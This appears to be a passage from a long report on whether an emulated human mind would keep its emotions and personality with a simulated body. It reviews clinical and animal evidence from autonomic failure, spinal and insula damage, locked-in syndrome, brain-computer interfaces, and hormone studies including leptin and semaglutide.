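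In pure autonomic failure, the nerve cells outside the brain that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate, usually in middle age or later. Patients often faint when they stand up. A fright has little effect on their heart or skin, although they can still move and feel touch.

A spinal injury cuts off signals between brain and body in both directions, but this disease mostly spares the sensory nerves, so the brain still receives accurate signals from a body that hardly reacts. In this report's terms for body simulation faults, the arousal signal is closer to frozen than to missing. It isn't completely frozen, because these patients' blood pressure varies a great deal as they sit, stand and eat.

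In 2001 Hugo Critchley, Christopher Mathias and Raymond Dolan scanned the brains of such patients. They found unusual activity in the upper brainstem whatever the patients were doing, and in the cingulate and parietal cortex during particular tasks. They also reported subtle impairments in emotional response. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) compared patients with healthy people on a wider set of tests. The patients did as well as the healthy group at recognising facial expressions, working out what other people were thinking and judging social situations. They scored worse only on a test of attributing emotions, and not for any one emotion in particular.

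The disease might have caused that weakness in another way. Heims, Martin and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure*, found that some patients had trouble with speed, attention and planning. They suspected that low blood pressure had deprived the brain of blood, though the lack of bodily arousal might also have contributed. A simulated body could have the blood pressure problem only if someone chose to simulate it.

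Sympathectomy, an operation that cuts or clamps sympathetic nerves in the chest to stop severe sweating or blushing, has a related effect. A commenter on mingyuan and Tyre's essay cites one patient who reported large changes in personality, perception, thinking and the quality of consciousness after the operation. The commenter also quotes an encyclopaedia's account of a large study in which psychiatric patients became less fearful and less alert.

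The first of these is one patient's account, reported secondhand, and people who regret an operation are more likely to write about it than people who no longer think about it. The second result may have a bodily cause, but people who dread blushing in public also have less to dread once the blushing stops. A complete spinal cord injury in the neck disconnects the brain from these nerves and many others. If losing them were enough to transform a personality, spinal patients ought to report such transformations regularly, unless they attribute the change to paralysis. The complaints deserve a study with tests before and after surgery, but they are too weak as evidence to support predictions about emulations.

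### Gut feelings and card games

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis holds that bodily reactions guide decisions, so people who have lost those reactions should choose badly. The usual test is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players try to win money by drawing 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay large rewards but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay less but make money overall. Nobody tells the players this. Healthy people gradually move to the better decks, but patients with damage to the middle of the frontal lobes keep returning to the worse ones.

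In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the card task to 20 people with a complete spinal cord break at the sixth neck vertebra and to 20 matched healthy people. The two groups chose similar cards and ended with similar sums. North and O'Carroll suggest that the vagus nerve and hormones may matter at least as much to decisions as the spinal cord. They also cite a conference report in which people with damaged peripheral nerves played badly.

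*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* reports that patients with autonomic failure also played normally. This is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because their bodies hardly react, so an intact vagus would have little to transmit. The paper attributes the result to established habits and "as-if" responses, which people who develop the disease late in life can rely on.

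An emulated adult would have those old habits too. But nobody can use old habits to work out which of four unfamiliar decks is bad, so these patients must have learned something new with little help from their bodies. Perhaps the brain reproduces its old response to losing money and attaches it to the new deck. If so, an emulation could acquire new markers without a body, which Damasio's account did not seem to imply.

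With that explanation, no result on this task could count against the theory, because poor play would be evidence for the body loop and good play would be evidence for the as-if loop. Players may also do well simply by noticing which decks are losing them money. If so, normal play reveals little about gut feelings, and it is weak evidence that an emulation with no body would choose its friends well.

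### People without an insula

Other patients still have the nerves that carry signals from the body but have lost a part of the brain that receives them. In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, Damasio, Damasio and Tranel studied a man who had lost the insula on both sides to a viral infection. He still had feelings of every kind they examined, although some theorists had proposed that the insula is the only place where feelings arise.

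A second patient had even wider damage, including to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the middle of the frontal lobes. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) found that he was still aware of himself. Some tissue remained in these regions, but the University of Iowa's *New study points to a complex, diffuse patchwork of brain pathways* describes it as highly abnormal and largely disconnected. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reported that pain could still distress a patient who had no working insula, anterior cingulate or amygdala.

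Both men's bodies were still sending signals to their brainstems, so these cases don't show that feelings can occur without the body. Damasio and colleagues think that basic feelings arise in the brainstem and other structures below the cortex, while the cortex connects feelings to decisions and imagination. If so, an emulation with a detailed model of the cortex could not use it to make up for a crude brainstem or poor signals into it.

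The second man also took part in an experiment, reported in 2009, in which Sahib Khalsa and colleagues injected him with a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder. He turned a dial to show how strongly he felt his heartbeat, and did this about as well as healthy people. When the researchers numbed the skin of his chest, he could no longer do it, though healthy people with numbed skin still could. People therefore seem to feel their heartbeat through at least two routes, one through nerves inside the body and one through the skin as the chest moves. If programmers simulated the first route but forgot the second, the emulated person might not notice that it was missing.

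### The trouble with counting heartbeats

Claims about interoception often depend on a simpler test. The researcher asks people to count their heartbeats for a short time without feeling for a pulse, and compares the count with a recording:

accuracy = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

A perfect count scores 1, but someone who can't feel their heartbeat can also score well. Suppose a man knows that a resting heart beats about 70 times a minute. If he counts steadily to 70 in a minute while his heart beats 74 times, he scores 0.95.

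People do seem to guess in this way. In 1999 Sabine Windmann and colleagues changed the heart rates of patients with pacemakers. The patients' counts of their heartbeats hardly changed, which suggests that they were reporting what they believed about their hearts. In 2018 Olivier Desmedt and colleagues told people to count only the beats they felt, and scores fell by about half.

These doubts weaken some of the evidence for dulled emotion after spinal injury. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* cites a link between less intense emotion and poorer awareness of the heartbeat in people with complete high injuries. The link may be real, since such an injury numbs the chest, so people can't feel their heartbeat through the skin there. But if the awareness scores come from counting heartbeats, they partly measure how well people know or guess their heart rate.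 The same problem affects the heartbeat counts in Danciut and colleagues' study of multiple sclerosis.

Heartbeat counting would be a poor test of an emulation, because a person who received no heartbeat signal could pass by relying on their remembered resting pulse. A test that changed the simulated heart rate without warning and asked the person to report when it changed would be much harder to pass by guessing.

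### A heart under outside control

All the patients described so far had lost signals or reactions. To test whether a bodily signal can cause an emotion, researchers have to create the signal, but drugs that speed up the heart usually act on other organs too.

In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a more precise method. They used a virus to give mouse heart muscle a light-sensitive protein, then dressed the mice in small vests fitted with a light. Each pulse of light passed through the skin and made the heart beat. In the behavioural tests, the light drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second out of every two seconds. Control mice received the same light but lacked the protein.

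The fast heartbeat by itself did not bother the mice. When it occurred on only one side of a box, they spent as much time on that side as on the other. But in a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, the 16 paced mice spent less time in the exposed arms than the 16 controls did. The paced mice also avoided the centre of an open space.

In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. Paced mice pressed as readily as the controls when pressing was safe. When a random 10 percent of presses brought a mild shock, the controls carried on, but the paced mice slowed down and three of the eight failed to finish. Control mice became that cautious only when the risk rose to 30 percent. The fast heart seems to have made a small danger feel like a larger one, as the predictive theories imply. Pacing at 660 beats a minute, within the normal range for a mouse, did not have this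 effect.

Recordings showed that fast pacing increased activity in the rear of the insula. Hsueh and colleagues then inhibited this region with a second light while the heart was racing. All six mice with an inhibited insula finished the lever task despite the shocks, compared with one of six whose insula was working normally. Inhibiting the middle of the frontal cortex did not help. Inhibiting the insula did not reduce anxiety when the heart was beating at its own pace, so the treatment did not calm the mice in general.

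The evidence that the heartbeat caused the caution is strong but has weaknesses. The experimenters knew which mice were in which group. The pacing also lowered blood pressure for short periods, and the brain may have responded to that. Hsueh and colleagues think this unlikely, because drugs that lower blood pressure tend to calm people or leave their anxiety unchanged.

They also tested whether repeated pacing had a lasting effect, which bears on the view that wrong signals retrain the mind. Some mice had one-hour sessions every other day for two weeks, and their ordinary level of anxiety did not change. That is mildly reassuring, but their hearts raced for only a quarter of each session, or about two hours in all, while an emulation might have the same fault for years.

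Two other experiments on mice suggest that signals from the body affect how long fear lasts. In 2021 Alexandra Klein, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues taught mice to fear a sound. When the frightened mice froze, their hearts slowed, which reduced activity in the insula. When the researchers inhibited the insula, or disturbed the signals from the body by stimulating the vagus nerve, they upset the balance between keeping a fear and unlearning it. An emulated mind whose heartbeat never changed might therefore hold on to old fears for too long, or lose useful ones too soon.

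*Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* describes how a mouse's slow, regular breathing while it freezes in fear sets up a matching rhythm in its frontal cortex. When the researchers weakened this rhythm, the mice started to freeze as often as before but stopped sooner. The driver with the burst tyre and others among Hohmann's patients described much the same thing. The prediction that an emulation's fear would start normally but end early is specific enough to test.

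### A missing signal and a false one

People who have lost bodily signals keep most of their emotional lives, but mice given a false heartbeat become anxious within minutes. Predictive theories may explain the difference. They hold that the brain estimates the body's state by taking a weighted average of its own prediction and the incoming signal. If the brain has learned to give a missing signal no weight, its estimate stays at its prediction, and fear feels roughly as it should. A false signal that still carries weight pulls the estimate away from the prediction, as the stuck heart rate did for the emulation that felt oddly calm.

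Human evidence also suggests that a false signal from the body can cause strong emotion. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain to breathe air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. One of them was known for showing no fear of snakes, spiders or haunted houses. All three panicked, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers. An error in the simulated carbon dioxide level of an emulation's blood could terrify it, even if its heart, stomach and skin were simulated perfectly.

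A false signal can affect emotion without travelling along the usual nerves. Bermond and colleagues describe a 1966 experiment in which Stuart Valins played people the sound of a racing heart and let them believe it was their own. The sound intensified their feelings much as real arousal does. They also cite research by Peter Tyrer on drugs that mimic some effects of adrenaline. Among healthy volunteers, only those who judged their fear by their bodily sensations were sensitive to the drugs. The same software fault might therefore frighten some emulated people and not others.

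The comparison between patients and mice has an obvious flaw, because the patients' changes had lasted years and the mice's only minutes. Hohmann's patients had lived with their injuries for at least two years, and those of Bermond and colleagues for more than one, so their brains had time to stop relying on the missing signals. An emulation would lose its old body as soon as it started running, and none of these studies shows what people feel in the first few days after such a loss.

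The patients also kept many of their body's signals. Those with spinal injuries kept the vagus nerve and most of their hormones, and those with autonomic failure kept most of their sensory nerves and hormones. All of them had grown up with working bodies and could draw on what they had learned. People with Möbius syndrome are born with paralysed faces, so they never had normal facial feedback to learn from. According to *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, they still experience emotions normally, so facial feedback seems unnecessary even for learning to feel. Nobody has studied a person who lost all these kinds of signal together.

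Programmers could not safely switch off every signal they cannot get right, because the brain responds to silence from some nerves as if it were a real reading. The pressure sensors in the great arteries fire more when blood pressure is high and less when it is low. If they fell silent, the brainstem would respond as though blood pressure had collapsed, and would keep signaling for a faster heart and tighter vessels. Patients who lose these nerves through surgery or radiation to the neck have surges of blood pressure and a racing heart, often with anxiety. To prevent this, the programmers would have to change the copied brainstem so that it no longer relied on the signal, or supply a frozen signal, held at an ordinary level of firing.

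## Personality and well-being in locked-in syndrome

A body simulation could send the brain excellent sensory signals but fail to carry out its commands. An emulated man might feel the heat of a bath but be unable to climb out of it. The nearest human case is locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. The stroke destroys fibres in the front of the pons that carry voluntary commands to the face, throat and limbs. According to Merck, it also damages the centres that control sideways eye movements. Most of the fibres for touch, and cells that help keep the brain awake, lie further back and often survive. The patient is awake and can think and hear, but the only movements left are blinking and moving the eyes up and down. Patients communicate by blinking, or by looking up when someone reads out the right letter.

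*Boosting brain–computer interfaces with functional electrical stimulation* distinguishes this classical form from an incomplete form, in which some other movement remains, and a complete form, in which even the eyes are paralysed. After a stroke, the condition stays the same or improves, but amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles, can take a patient through all these stages.

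The syndrome is a poor model of an emulation without a body, because these patients have one. Their glands still release hormones, the vagus nerve still works, and they still sleep. Many also keep much of their sensation. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 percent of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those in pain did not tell clinical staff. These patients have lost most control of their bodies, so they can help show what happens to a person whose brain can hardly act. A high spinal injury, by contrast, takes away most sensation but spares the face and voice.

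Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015) argue in *Locked-in syndrome* that the condition is a counterexample only to theories that equate having a body with moving it, not to every theory that ties the mind to the body. They prefer the enactive view, in which the body matters because it is a system that sustains itself, as a paralysed body still does. If they are right, studying locked-in patients cannot settle whether the body is part of the person, but it can still show how much personality depends on movement.

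### How patients rate their lives

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to fill in a questionnaire. Of these, 91 replied (54 percent), and 65 answered enough questions about their quality of life to be included in the analysis. They had been locked in for between 1 and 28 years, typically about 8. Since their strokes, 70 percent had recovered some movement in a limb, and 55 percent some speech.

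Each patient rated their present life on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period of their life before the stroke. Bruno and colleagues counted anyone at zero or above as happy, which is a generous standard because zero is only halfway between the worst and best times of someone's life. By that standard, 47 patients (72 percent) were happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 (28 percent) were unhappy, with a median of −4. But at least half of the happy group gave a rating of +3 or more, which most healthy people would not expect to do in their position.

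Patients were more likely to be happy if they had been locked in for longer, were not anxious or had recovered some speech. Unhappy patients were more often dissatisfied with their mobility, their leisure and their ability to deal with what happened to them. Income, education, religion and having a partner made no clear difference. Together, the factors explained only 38 percent of the variation in well-being, and Bruno and colleagues suggest that personality, which they could not examine, might account for some of the rest.

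Other answers in the same survey make the happy ratings harder to interpret. Only 21 percent of the patients spent most of the day on activities they thought important. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, compared with 14 percent of the unhappy group. But only 4 of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

The ratings also seem to last. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reports ratings on the same scale from 2007 and 2013. Of the 30 patients who gave a rating in both years, 11 gave a higher one in 2013, 10 gave the same one and 9 gave a lower one. Physical decline had little visible effect. Eleven of the 39 patients who answered in 2013 had developed chronic pain or come to need a new feeding tube, breathing tube or catheter. Their average rating was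 0.8, compared with 1.6 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients who relied on a yes-no code gave lower ratings, but this link disappeared once Rousseau and colleagues allowed for suicidal thoughts.

Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that patients' well-being was mostly reasonable. But between 27 and 68 percent of patients, depending on the study, had thought about suicide or euthanasia.

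The samples probably overrepresent happy patients. Rousseau and colleagues sent out 197 questionnaires in 2007 and got 67 back, and the 39 patients who answered again in 2013 were about a fifth of those first approached. Unhappy patients may have been less willing to fill in a form by blinking. In the survey by Bruno and colleagues, patients who skipped the questions on well-being had more pain and less education than those who answered them. Most patients also needed a carer's help to reply, and they may have been reluctant to tell someone they depended on that they were miserable. Both surveys recruited through the same association within about a year of each other, so they probably share many respondents and should not count as independent evidence.

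The link between happiness and time could also appear because unhappy patients die sooner, leaving survivors who look as if they have adapted. Rousseau and colleagues knew of only two deaths among their 67 patients in six years, so death alone may not explain much, but they lost touch with many more patients.

### A changing standard

Even an honest and representative patient might be judging her well-being by a new standard. Researchers call this response shift, and it can take three forms. She may recalibrate, so that a day without choking, once unremarkable, now counts as a good day. She may reprioritise, and care more about her daughter's visits than about her career. Or she may reconceptualise, and come to mean something different by "a good life".

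Bruno and colleagues chose their scale partly to limit this problem, because patients compare the present with their own past instead of with other patients. But the scale brings in a shift of its own. In effect, a rating is

rating = −5 + 10 × (now − worst) / (best − worst)

Suppose that a woman's well-being was 10 units in the best period of her life and 4 in her worst period before the stroke, and is 7 now. Her rating is 0. But if her well-being was only 1 in the first months after the stroke, those months become her new worst period, and her rating rises to +1.7 although she is no happier, because she is comparing her life with a worse period. Memory may also lower the rating, because people with paralysis sometimes remember their earlier lives as better than they were.

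A better method would be to ask patients how they feel at many moments during the week. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* separates this experienced well-being from evaluated well-being, a person's judgement of their life as a whole, and warns that an injury may change the standards a person uses to make that judgement. An emulation could likewise report a good life because its expectations had fallen.

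Response shift makes happiness harder to measure, but it may be the most interesting result for someone asking whether a person has changed. Bruno and colleagues suggest that happy patients managed to reorder their needs and values, while unhappy ones could not let go of the values of their former lives. If this is true, the patients who coped best also changed the most, and an emulation that became content with a poor body might differ more from the original person than one that remained dissatisfied.

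Nobody has measured the same patients' values before and after they became locked in. It would also be easy to assume that patients no longer value something because they can no longer do it. A mountaineer who now talks only about his son's schoolwork may have stopped caring about mountains, or he may just see no point in discussing them. One way to find out would be to ask him what he would do if he recovered. If he would be climbing again within a month, his values have probably changed less than his conversation suggests.

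### Feeling like the same person

In *From armchair to wheelchair*, Nizzi, Demertzi and colleagues (2012) asked patients directly whether they were still themselves. They sent 15 statements to 168 members of the same association and analysed replies from 44. The statements covered identity, such as "I still am the same person", as well as the patient's body and meaning in life. Patients blinked between one and four times to show how much they agreed. Twenty healthy medical professionals also responded, imagining that they were locked in.

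Each answer scored between −2 and +2, so totals could range from −30 to +30. Positive scores indicated continuity with the old self. The patients averaged 3 and the professionals −1. More patients than professionals had a positive total, and Nizzi and colleagues conclude that most patients feel like the same person as before.

That conclusion is fair, but an average of 3 out of a possible 30 is only slightly positive. The standard deviation was 7, so if the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of the patients scored below zero. The two groups differed clearly only on the statements about meaning in life. The professionals' guesses about identity did not differ significantly from the patients' answers.

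Patients who accepted their paralysed bodies or found their lives meaningful tended to feel more continuous with their old selves. Nizzi and colleagues take this as evidence that the body remains an important part of a person's sense of identity. The correlations were modest (about 0.3), and depression alone could produce them, since a depressed patient may reject their body, their life and their present self. These patients could also still feel their bodies, as Nizzi and colleagues point out, and someone who could neither move nor feel might answer quite differently.

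Feeling like the same person is weak evidence of having the same personality. A patient might not notice a change, as with the calm driver whose temperament someone had secretly altered. Comparing personality tests from before and after the stroke would help, but no one seems to have done this. Yoshiki and colleagues list 17 questionnaires and tests across their 13 studies, and none is a general test of personality. The closest are scales for a person's usual level of anxiety and for difficulty describing feelings, which the researchers used only after the patients had become locked in.

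Comparing personality before and after locked-in syndrome is difficult mostly because nobody can predict who will have a stroke in the pons. ALS gives more warning, so researchers could test patients soon after diagnosis and again once they could move only their eyes. They could also ask relatives about patients' personalities, although carers tend to rate patients' well-being lower than the patients do and might misjudge personality too. Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *Locked‐in syndrome*, interviewed a 54-year-old patient and his wife about his life. This is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from only one couple.

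Memoirs offer some reassurance that personality can survive locked-in syndrome. The magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by blinking his left eyelid, and the book is witty, vain and angry by turns. Maciejewicz (2022), in *Neuroscience of consciousness in the locked‐in syndrome*, considers patients' own accounts the best source on what the condition is like, and notes that researchers have examined only a small fraction of them. People who write memoirs are unusually determined to be heard, so they may not be typical of patients with the condition.

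### Reading faces without moving one's own

Locked-in syndrome does seem to impair the ability to recognise some emotions in other people's faces. Pistoia, Conson and colleagues (2010), in *Impaired Conscious Recognition of Negative Facial Expressions in Patients with Locked-in Syndrome*, asked patients to identify the emotions in photographs of faces. The patients recognised happiness and surprise but were worse than healthy people at recognising negative emotions, which they tended to confuse with one another. Their ratings of their own reactions to emotional scenes were normal.

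People with complete spinal injuries show nearly the opposite pattern: they recognise faces normally but struggle to judge their own reactions. The two results suggest that losing different connections to the body weakens different abilities, rather than dulling all emotion. Both patient groups were small, so this interpretation is tentative.

Pistoia and colleagues explain the result by mimicry. People slightly copy the expressions they see, which may help them recognise the emotion. A patient who cannot frown would lose this help. If that explanation is right, an emulation without a working virtual face might mistake its wife's sadness for anger and start answering her defensively. She might then reasonably say that its personality had changed.

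Brain damage is the rival explanation. For *Disembodied Mind* (2016), Pistoia, Cornia and colleagues scanned 11 locked-in patients about nine months after their injuries and compared them with 44 healthy people. Parts of the patients' frontal and parietal cortex were smaller, as was the insula on both sides. The stroke also cuts connections through the pons between the cortex and the cerebellum, which helps predict the results of movement. Either kind of damage could impair recognition of faces. The researchers did not test these patients' thinking or emotions, and a single scan cannot show when the size difference arose.

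In 2010 Kathleen Rives Bogart and David Matsumoto tested 37 people with Möbius syndrome, who are born with facial paralysis, and found that they recognised expressions about as well as other people. Mimicry is therefore not essential for recognising expressions in someone who has never been able to mimic them. An adult who suddenly loses mimicry after relying on it for fifty years might still struggle, at least until they learn another way, and an emulated adult would be in that position.

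Some locked-in patients also laugh or cry uncontrollably when they do not feel amused or sad. Doctors attribute these outbursts to the brain injury, but a visitor who did not know this might think a reserved man had become sentimental.

### When no action has an effect

A patient who can still blink can change things around him, for example by asking someone to open a window. Some patients with ALS eventually lose even the ability to blink. They can then no longer tell anyone how they feel, and according to *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, doctors may be unable to determine from an ordinary examination whether they are conscious.

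In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer pooled results from 35 patients, most of them with ALS, who had trained with brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into choices such as "yes" or a letter of the alphabet. None of the seven patients who were completely locked in could reliably answer even yes or no. Among the others, the degree of paralysis made no difference to how well they did. Kübler and Birbaumer asked whether goal-directed thought might die out in people who can no longer act.

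Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* that the brain learns to plan through a repeated sequence in which a situation prompts an action, the action has an effect, and the brain compares that effect with the one it expected. In complete paralysis, no effect ever follows. Eventually, they reason, the brain would stop producing plans, and then the ideas behind them.

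According to the theory, comfort alone would not prevent this. A nurse may turn the patient's pillow ten times a day, but never in response to his wishes. An emulation might face the same problem if programmers gave it pleasant sensations but did not connect its motor commands to anything. This would be a more general form of the retraining that made the woman with frozen hunger lose interest in food.

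An obvious objection to the theory is that people can act inside their heads. A paralysed man can do sums, plan a speech or try to remember every street in his home town, and know whether he has succeeded. There are also more ordinary explanations for why the seven patients did not communicate. ALS can damage the frontal lobes, the patients' sleep and attention may have been disturbed, or the devices may not have been good enough.

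Silvoni and colleagues, who include Birbaumer, say that one completely locked-in patient could refute the idea by learning to communicate through a device that he had never controlled before.

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man in his thirties with ALS. He last communicated with his eyes in February 2019, and the next month surgeons placed two small grids of electrodes in parts of his brain that control movement. When someone else moved his fingers, neurons near the electrodes responded. When he tried to move his own hand, tongue or feet, or imagined doing so, the researchers found no consistent signal.

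After nearly three months they tried another method, playing him a tone that rose when certain neurons fired faster and fell when they fired more slowly. He changed the pitch on the first day and could match a target tone 12 days later. He then used a high tone for yes and a low tone for no to accept or reject groups of letters that a computer voice read out.

He spelled about one character a minute. The researchers visited or connected remotely on 135 days, and he could try the speller on 107 of them. On 44 days he produced something that three of the researchers judged intelligible. He asked for socks at night, a head massage from his mother, goulash soup, and beer through his feeding tube. He wanted to hear an album by the band Tool, played loud. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him and invited him to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*. He also suggested improvements to the software,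 in English because two of the researchers were not native German speakers.

In these messages, he expressed goals, affection and consideration for other people many months after he had lost all practical means of acting. No one tested his personality, but his wishes do not seem to have faded, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the theory.

Several details keep the case from being decisive. The patient had been unable to communicate for only about four months when he learned the new method, and he already knew the layout of the speller. Later analysis found faint differences between his eye movements for yes and no. These were too small to use, but they may mean that his paralysis was not quite complete. Silvoni and colleagues conclude that the theory needs revising and that the length of paralysis and support from family and carers probably both matter. Independent replication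 would be especially valuable because in 2019 *PLOS Biology* retracted an earlier paper by Chaudhary, Birbaumer and others that reported yes-or-no communication with completely locked-in patients by a different method.

*Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* describes a second case. Three patients with advanced ALS used a device that detected the brain's response to flickering coloured lights. One became completely locked in during the 27-month study and could still use the device to answer yes-or-no questions. This patient had learned to use it beforehand, so the case shows that purposeful control can survive the loss of movement, but not that someone can acquire it afterwards.

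Because the German patient's attempted movements failed, a narrower version of the theory remains possible, in which plans to move fade but wishes do not. Results from other implants suggest that disuse alone does not erase these plans either. In 2025 Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues turned a woman's silent attempts to speak into a synthetic voice almost as she made them, 18 years after a brainstem stroke took away her speech. That year, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with ALS or a brainstem stroke had only imagined saying. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man with ALS and severely slurred speech who was still conversing with 97.5 percent accuracy more than eight months after his operation. But the woman and this man could both still move a little, so they had never gone through a period when every attempt to move failed.

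If purposeful thought persists only when it has effects on the world, an emulation may not need many of them. The German patient could communicate only one character a minute on his good days, but he still asked for a new bed and asked to go along to a barbecue. Programmers could read the activity of every simulated neuron, which no surgeon can do in a living brain, and could turn an emulation's attempted speech into text long before they had a working virtual arm.

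## Do hormones hold personality in place?

The paralysed and locked-in patients described so far kept nearly all their hormones, which may partly explain why their personalities seemed to survive. An emulation could have the opposite problem, with accurate nerve signals but badly simulated glands.

There is good evidence that hormones shift moods and appetites. It is harder to judge whether they also hold traits in place, so that a lasting change in some hormone would make a patient woman less patient. Researchers who alter people's hormones usually measure how those people feel, and much less often measure their personality traits.

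### Minutes at the membrane, days in the nucleus

Cortisol, testosterone, estradiol and progesterone are steroids, small fatty molecules that pass through a cell's membrane. Inside a neuron, a steroid binds to a receptor protein. The pair then attaches to the DNA near certain genes and changes how often the cell copies them into RNA, so the cell makes more or less of particular proteins. These include parts of the channels and receptors that set how easily the neuron fires. This process takes hours, and the proteins can last for days.

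Steroids can also act within minutes at the cell membrane. The body turns some progesterone into allopregnanolone, which attaches to the GABA-A receptor, the main receptor through which neurons inhibit each other, and strengthens that inhibition. *Transcriptional and cell type profiles of cortical brain regions* links cortisol's fast effects to endocannabinoids, molecules that a neuron sends backwards across a synapse to reduce the signals it receives.

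The slow route could hide a fault. Suppose that a neuron makes some protein in proportion to a hormone's level, and that half of the protein breaks down every three days. If a software error halves the hormone, the amount of protein after t days, as a share of normal, is

P(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−t/3)

The protein has fallen by only 0.5 percent after an hour, but it is at 75 percent of its starting level after three days and 53 percent after twelve. An afternoon-long test would reveal little beyond the membrane effects.

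After a repair, the protein would take as long to recover. Changes to the wiring could last even longer. The daily rhythm of rodents' equivalent of cortisol regulates the growth of dendritic spines, the tiny projections that receive many of a neuron's connections, according to *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks*.

### Appetite without leptin

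A few people are born unable to make leptin, the hormone from fat tissue that signals how much energy the body has stored. They are hungry almost all the time and become severely obese as children. Leptin injections greatly reduce how much they eat.

*The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS* describes a 2007 study in which Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues scanned the brains of two such patients as they looked at pictures of food, before and after leptin treatment. Without leptin, the nucleus accumbens and caudate, regions involved in reward, were more active for foods the patients liked more, even when they had just eaten. With leptin, this was true only when they were fasting. Farooqi told Scientific American that the hormone let them "discriminate between appetizing and bland foods", as other people do after a meal.

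Leptin therefore changed what these patients wanted as well as how hungry they felt. This resembles the taste-based version of Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which a brain that always registers its energy as low keeps finding food rewarding.

Leptin's effect on eating is much more certain than its effect on the brain. *The Effects of Leptin Replacement on Neural Plasticity* reports that seven days of leptin reduced activity in the reward regions of Farooqi's patients, but that the reward regions of a 15-year-old Austrian girl became active after three days of it. Changes in her amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex were still present after two years. With one or two patients in each study, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the dose, the timing or the person.

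In 2004 Julio Licinio and colleagues described three leptin-deficient adults who had seemed docile and childlike, and who became more assertive within weeks of starting treatment. This looks like a change in personality, but the study had no comparison group, and relief from constant hunger might make anybody more assertive. These adults had also grown up without leptin, whereas an emulated person would lose it after decades of having it, which is more like an extreme version of dieting.

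### Drugs that imitate a gut hormone

After a meal, the gut releases the hormone GLP-1, which reduces appetite. Enzymes destroy it within minutes, so its level rises and falls with eating. Semaglutide, the drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, acts on the same receptors, but its level takes about a week to fall by half. People who inject it weekly have a fullness signal that hardly varies, so they are a fair model of a signal frozen at a high level.

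Many people who take GLP-1 weight-loss drugs lose interest in alcohol as well as food. In an American survey described in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026), nearly half of the drinkers who started one said they had cut back within three months. People who start a weight-loss drug may be trying to drink less anyway, so the randomised trials are better evidence.

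In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 people who were not trying to stop drinking either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Craving fell more on the drug, with a standardised effect of 0.39, which the researchers class as medium. The treated group drank on as many days as the placebo group, but drank less each time. They also drank less when offered their favourite drink in a laboratory, though only 25 people provided complete data for that test. Depression scores did not change, so the drug seems to have reduced the desire to drink without altering general mood.

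*Once weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen et al., 2026) reports a larger trial, which ran for 26 weeks at full dose. The 108 participants had obesity and wanted help with their drinking, and all were offered therapy. The share of days with heavy drinking fell by 41 percentage points on semaglutide and by 26 on placebo. Craving, on a 30-point scale, fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and by 6.1 on placebo. A blood marker of alcohol confirmed that the semaglutide group was drinking less. But 57 percent of that group had nausea, compared with 7 percent on placebo, so many patients could probably guess what they were taking. Feeling sick may also have put them off alcohol.

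The third trial, which tested semaglutide pills in 50 people, had mixed results. Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) reports that the pills made no significant difference to craving after people had held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes, which was the trial's main measure (AJMC, 2026). In everyday life, patients taking the pills reported fewer cravings than the placebo group. The laboratory test relied on a single question, which may explain the mismatch.

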